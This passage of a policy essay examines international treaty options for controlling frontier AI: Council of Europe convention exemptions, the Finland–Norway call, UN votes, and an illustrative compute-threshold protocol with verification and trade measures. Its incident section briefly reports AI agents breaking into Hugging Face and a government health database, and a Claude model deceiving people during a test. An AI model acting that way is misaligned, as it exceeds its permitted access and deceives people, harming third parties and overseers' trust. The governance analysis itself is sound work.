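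Article 16 comes closest to addressing worries about frontier AI. It requires parties to adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, including monitoring and, "where appropriate", testing before a system's first use. Each party must also "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but it can comply without banning anything.

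Each party must report to the conference of the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about AI in its own agencies and in private companies. The conference will choose the format and could ask for figures, but the treaty doesn't require any.

The rules for companies are looser than those for public authorities. During the negotiations, the United States and several other governments wanted the treaty to cover only the public sector, while the European Union wanted companies included. Under the compromise, each party declares whether it will apply the convention's principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures". According to the declarations in Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway will apply the principles, the European Union will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen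 other measures.

Three exemptions take much of frontier AI out of the treaty:

- National defence is outside its scope altogether.
- Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although these must still respect international law.
- It does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

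The research exemption would probably cover an unreleased model that a company uses only in its own laboratory. If the model broke into a hospital's computers during a test, the exemption might no longer apply, but by then the harm would have happened. The one exception is Article 25, which requires parties to exchange useful information about AI's significant effects, "as appropriate", including risks that arise in research. This duty is weak, but governments could use it to share reports of laboratory incidents.

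SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who called the convention's principles and obligations "overbroad and fraught with caveats" and questioned whether anyone could enforce them effectively. The security exemption supports her criticism, because a government can describe almost any advanced model as a matter of national security.

The convention sets no limit on frontier AI partly because its drafters started from human rights law, which protects people from particular harms and does not restrict how much of a technology is built or used. A limit on training compute would have fit poorly with that approach, and it would have needed the agreement of the United States, which was already resisting general duties for companies.

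### Protocols and ratifications

The preamble to the Council of Europe's AI convention recognises the treaty's "framework character" and says "further instruments" may supplement it. An early draft mentioned "binding or non-binding" instruments for specific sectors. The final treaty omits both the words "binding or non-binding" and the reference to sectors, and it has no article on adopting protocols. The conference of the parties may only consider supplementing or amending the treaty.

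The AI convention has no protocol clause, but this does not rule out a protocol. The 1979 air pollution convention had no such clause either, and its parties later adopted eight protocols. But they met every year, whereas the AI convention's conference meets "whenever necessary", or when a majority of parties or the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers asks for it. Governments would also have to want a protocol on frontier AI from the Council of Europe, to which neither the United States nor China belongs.

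Twenty states and the European Union had signed the convention by late October 2026, according to the Treaty Database. The signatories include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel. Only the European Union had ratified it, at a meeting in Moldova on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, and then a waiting period of more than three months. Even if four more states had ratified the day after the October count, the treaty could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027. It therefore binds nobody in December 2026, 27 months after it opened for signature.

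### Proposals for a wider treaty

Villalobos and Maas reviewed proposals for new international AI institutions and found that most left out the details of treaty design. They also criticize many for relying on loose analogies with existing bodies. Four proposals or models do address how governments might get from a general treaty to specific rules.

In 2024 Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention on global AI challenges. The convention would cover sharing AI's benefits as well as managing its dangers, which would give states with no AI industry a reason to join. A separate protocol would cover public safety and security, so governments could negotiate the safety rules without first settling everything else.

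Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid convention with a wide scope and, where states already agree, specific obligations from the start. Drafters could also list the planned protocols in the convention, so that a later conference would not have to argue over whether to negotiate them. The 1992 biodiversity convention did something similar by requiring its parties to consider a protocol on modified organisms.

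A third model follows the Paris Agreement, with each government writing its own plan and reporting on it. Sixteen companies made a similar commitment at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, when they promised to publish the thresholds at which they would consider an AI model's risks intolerable. National pledges would be the easiest of the four models to agree on, but they would also let the governments with the most advanced developers decide how much to restrain those developers.

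Singapore made the most recent suggestion on 26 September 2026, when its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that governments should "explore all options, including the idea of" a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports the speech, though Balakrishnan's wording was more tentative than the headline. He thought it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. He wanted testing before release, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and perhaps an institution with some of the functions of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common legal framework.

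| Proposal | First step | Source of specific limits |
|---|---|---|
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Convention on benefits and risks | A safety protocol |
| Villalobos and Maas | Convention with some firm duties | The convention itself, then protocols |
| Paris model | Duty to submit national plans | Each government |
| Singapore | Talks on a UN convention | Not yet specified |

### The Finland–Norway call and the two leading AI powers

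Finland and Norway had published a joint appeal five days before Balakrishnan's speech. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) carries the names of leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries and of the president of the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them, though others could still join.

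The signatories ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation. They ask governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Garekar describes the appeal as a call for binding oversight, but the text does not use the word "binding" or ask for a treaty. However, its proposal to convene states is more specific than anything in the Council of Europe convention, because it links a diplomatic response to a measurement.

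The American government opposes this direction. On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, American diplomats had earlier made the same objection to a resolution on military AI. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024, the year it signed the Council of Europe convention. Its position changed after a new president took office, so a later administration could reverse it.

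China argues for rules centred on the UN. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that China's "Xiong'an Vision" of October 2026 again supports UN-centred regulation, together with more open-source cooperation for developing countries. Developing countries have reason to support this, since a UN advisory body found that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly in the global South, had no part in seven major AI governance initiatives. But China gives up little by supporting the UN as a forum, and would give up much more by letting foreign inspectors into its data centres or capping its own developers.

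### The divided UN vote of November 2026

The General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions and includes every member state, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. The UN announced the result on 25 November in a press release titled "Second Committee Approves 13 Resolutions, amid Divisions over AI Governance, International Trade". The vote seems to have taken place the evening before, because the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported it while it was still 24 November in New York. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on the press release, gives 47 abstentions, while Russian accounts give 42.

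The draft affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. It also supports the UN's scientific panel and its yearly meeting on the subject, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026), the draft calls for technology transfer, stronger "digital sovereignty" and a narrower digital divide. Kommersant counts 13 points, one of which requires respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life cycle. The co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. None of the provisions in these accounts would start work on a treaty or restrict frontier AI.

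The 57 opponents had different objections. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, argued that it departed from an earlier commitment and prejudged a separate UN process on digital policy. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Norway also voted no, two months after leading the call for an international institution. The vote is therefore a poor guide to who would support an AI convention.

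The November vote shows how quickly agreement on the UN's AI bodies has weakened. In February, according to a UN record, only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against the scientific panel's members. Zambia, which abstained in November, complained that poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Global Dialogue. Funding might win Zambia's support for a treaty more easily than changes to its wording would. The full General Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

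### An illustrative convention and protocol

The design below is an illustration. No government has proposed it, and its thresholds are invented to show how the parts would work together.

| Stage | Rule |
|---|---|
| Convention | Parties report every training run above 10²⁶ operations, and every serious AI incident they learn of within five days |
| Trigger | If outsiders confirm three serious incidents in twelve months, parties must open negotiations on a protocol within 60 days |
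| Protocol | Parties forbid training runs above 10²⁷ operations unless independent reviewers have approved the developer's safeguards |

For this purpose, a serious incident is one in which an AI system acts without permission against people or computers outside its developer's control. Someone other than the developer must confirm the incident before it counts towards the trigger, so that the count depends less on how hard each company searches its own records.

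The events of 2026 would have met this test. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had deceived real people during a security test. On 23 September, as the Center on International Cooperation notes, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Under the rule, parties would have had to begin talks by 22 November.

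The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons for thirteen years without agreeing to negotiate binding rules. A trigger that starts negotiations automatically removes the argument over whether to begin and brings reluctant governments together to consider the evidence. It does not oblige them to agree on anything, so the outcome still depends on what they want.

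Suppose they did agree on the protocol. Its clause on entry into force would then matter a great deal. In 2025 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in the large AI clusters it had identified, and China about 15 per cent. Take those shares as fixed, with 10 per cent for everyone else:

| Share of computing power needed | Could it start without the US? | Could it start without China? |
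|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Two-thirds, as in the Montreal Protocol | No | Yes |
| 90% | No | No |

At 90 per cent neither country would have to accept the limit before the other, which may be the only arrangement either would consider. Each would also have a veto, as Russia did over Kyoto. At 20 per cent the protocol could start with China and a few smaller countries, but three-quarters of the computing power would be outside it.

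### Delay and secrecy

Governments might take too long to bring limits into force. The ozone regime, the fastest of the three main examples, took 45 months from the adoption of its convention to its first limit in force. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, it would fall about fiftyfold in that time. A system that took 10²⁷ operations to build at the start of that period could be built with 2 × 10²⁵ by the end.

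Negotiators could save time by adopting the protocol together with the convention, as Mediterranean governments did with their ban on dumping. Treaty law also lets states apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. But these methods only shorten the procedure, which was seldom the main cause of delay. The hybrid design is useful because duties to report incidents could begin early even if talks on a limit dragged on.

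Secrecy is harder to deal with because companies want to protect their methods and governments want to protect their military programmes. But a report on training compute can give only the total, without revealing the model's design or data. The Soviet Union accepted a comparable arrangement in 1979, under which it reported how much sulphur crossed its border without disclosing where its factories were.

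An inspector can roughly check a developer's reported compute against its electricity use. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, a training run of 6 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 417 million chip-hours and use 583 gigawatt-hours. If the developer reported only half that compute, the report would account for 292 gigawatt-hours. An inspector who read the data centre's meter would see the discrepancy, but the developer could claim that the other chips had been answering customers' questions. The inspector would also need the operating logs to check that claim.

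The check fails if the treaty copies the exemptions in the Council of Europe convention, because a government could classify its largest training run as national security work and report nothing. Parties could instead include military runs in a national total without describing them, but states that refuse to count their autonomous weapons may refuse this too.

### The lack of a substitute and the ageing of thresholds

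Refrigerator makers could replace CFCs and go on selling refrigerators, but a developer that stops at a compute limit has no other way to make an equally capable model, at least for a while. It may lose customers to a rival that continues. A government could also lose military and scientific advantages. Balakrishnan's doubts about a halt are based on the same incentives.

The illustrative protocol addresses this by making the limit conditional, so that an approved frontier model can substitute for an unapproved one. It might also create demand for better safeguards, much as the CFC phase-out created a market for new solvents. But approval requires someone who can tell whether the safeguards work. METR's reviewers, who saw Anthropic's internal report, were not confident that the company's methods would detect a rise in risk. Until reviewers can do better, they would have to approve models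 they could not properly judge or refuse nearly all of them. Refusing nearly all of them would turn the conditional limit into the kind of halt that the leading developers' governments have shown no sign of accepting.

Small models and specialised systems would supply many of AI's benefits while staying below the limit. The design's weakest point is that they would not satisfy a government that wants the most capable model because its rival might have one.

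Thresholds also go out of date as training methods improve. To hold performance roughly steady, the cap would have to fall:

L(t) = L₀ × 2^(−t/h)

Here L₀ is the initial cap, t is the number of months since it began and h is the number of months in which the compute needed for a given performance halves. With a cap of 10²⁷ operations and a halving time of eight months:

| Months | Cap |
|---|---|
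| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 8 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 16 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 24 | 1.25 × 10²⁶ |

The parties could lower the cap by vote, as they can under the Montreal Protocol's adjustments clause. If they met once a year and each decision took six months to become binding, the cap could be up to 18 months out of date, which would let developers increase effective compute almost fivefold. A schedule written into the protocol would avoid that delay but might lower the cap at the wrong rate. If the true halving time were six months, methods would improve sixteenfold in two years while the cap fell eightfold, and the most capable permitted model would have twice as much effective compute as at the start.

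A falling cap also affects more people over time. After about 38 months, it would drop below the compute that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 in 2024. Inspectors would then have to monitor many ordinary data centres as well as a few enormous ones, and companies and universities that had never been near the frontier would need approval. The parties could add tests of what a model can do, so that harmless models above the cap would pass easily, but they would have to keep the tests up to date too.

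### Chips and market access as trade measures

None of this would restrain a country that stayed out. The Montreal Protocol dealt with non-members by cutting off their trade in CFCs. Members of an AI convention could similarly refuse to sell chips to non-members or to buy their models.

Chips look promising because few companies can make advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features. If the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands all belonged to the protocol, they could deny non-members most new advanced chips. American export controls already show that governments can restrict chips, but China cannot escape them by joining a treaty. To work like Montreal's trade ban, the restrictions would have to end for a country that accepted the limit and let others verify it. American officials who see the controls as a way to stay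 ahead of China would have little reason to offer those terms.

Non-members would also keep the chips they had. A country that had a million chips when the ban began, got no more, and lost a fifth of its remaining stock each year would have 512,000 after three years. If training methods improved at the rate assumed above, each operation would achieve about 23 times as much by then, so the remaining chips could do work that would have needed nearly 12 million at the start. The ban would leave the country well behind members that could still buy chips, but it would not keep the country's models below the protocol's limit. China is also building its own supply, so a threat to withhold chips may lose force before any treaty is ready.

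Restricting market access would put direct pressure on developers. The European Union can already restrict or withdraw a model from its market under the AI Act, and other members of a protocol could pass similar laws. A developer might earn 40 billion dollars a year, 10 billion of it in member countries. If reporting and outside testing cost 1 billion, it would comply to keep those customers. If the limit made it hold back a new model at a cost of 15 billion, it would do better to leave those markets. On these figures, the threat of losing market access would be enough to enforce the convention's reporting duties but not the protocol's limit. With more members, a developer would lose more revenue by leaving, which is one reason the length of the Finland–Norway list matters.

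Banning AI models from non-members would hurt the members themselves. Parties to the Montreal Protocol were glad to keep out CFCs from non-members because doing so protected their own factories. Most countries have no frontier AI developer to protect, and their businesses would lose the best available models while competitors elsewhere kept them. Models with downloadable weights would get in anyway, because customs officers cannot stop people from downloading files. A developer that used its most capable model only for its own research, or sold it only to its own government, would have no exports to lose.

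Rewarding countries that join may be easier than punishing those that stay out. The Multilateral Fund paid for new equipment in developing countries, and an AI convention could offer them computing power, access to approved models and the means to test them. The Finland–Norway call includes a request for wider access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation, and supporters of the Russian draft wanted technology transfer. Such benefits could bring in much of the global South but would do little to persuade the United States or China, which already have the models.
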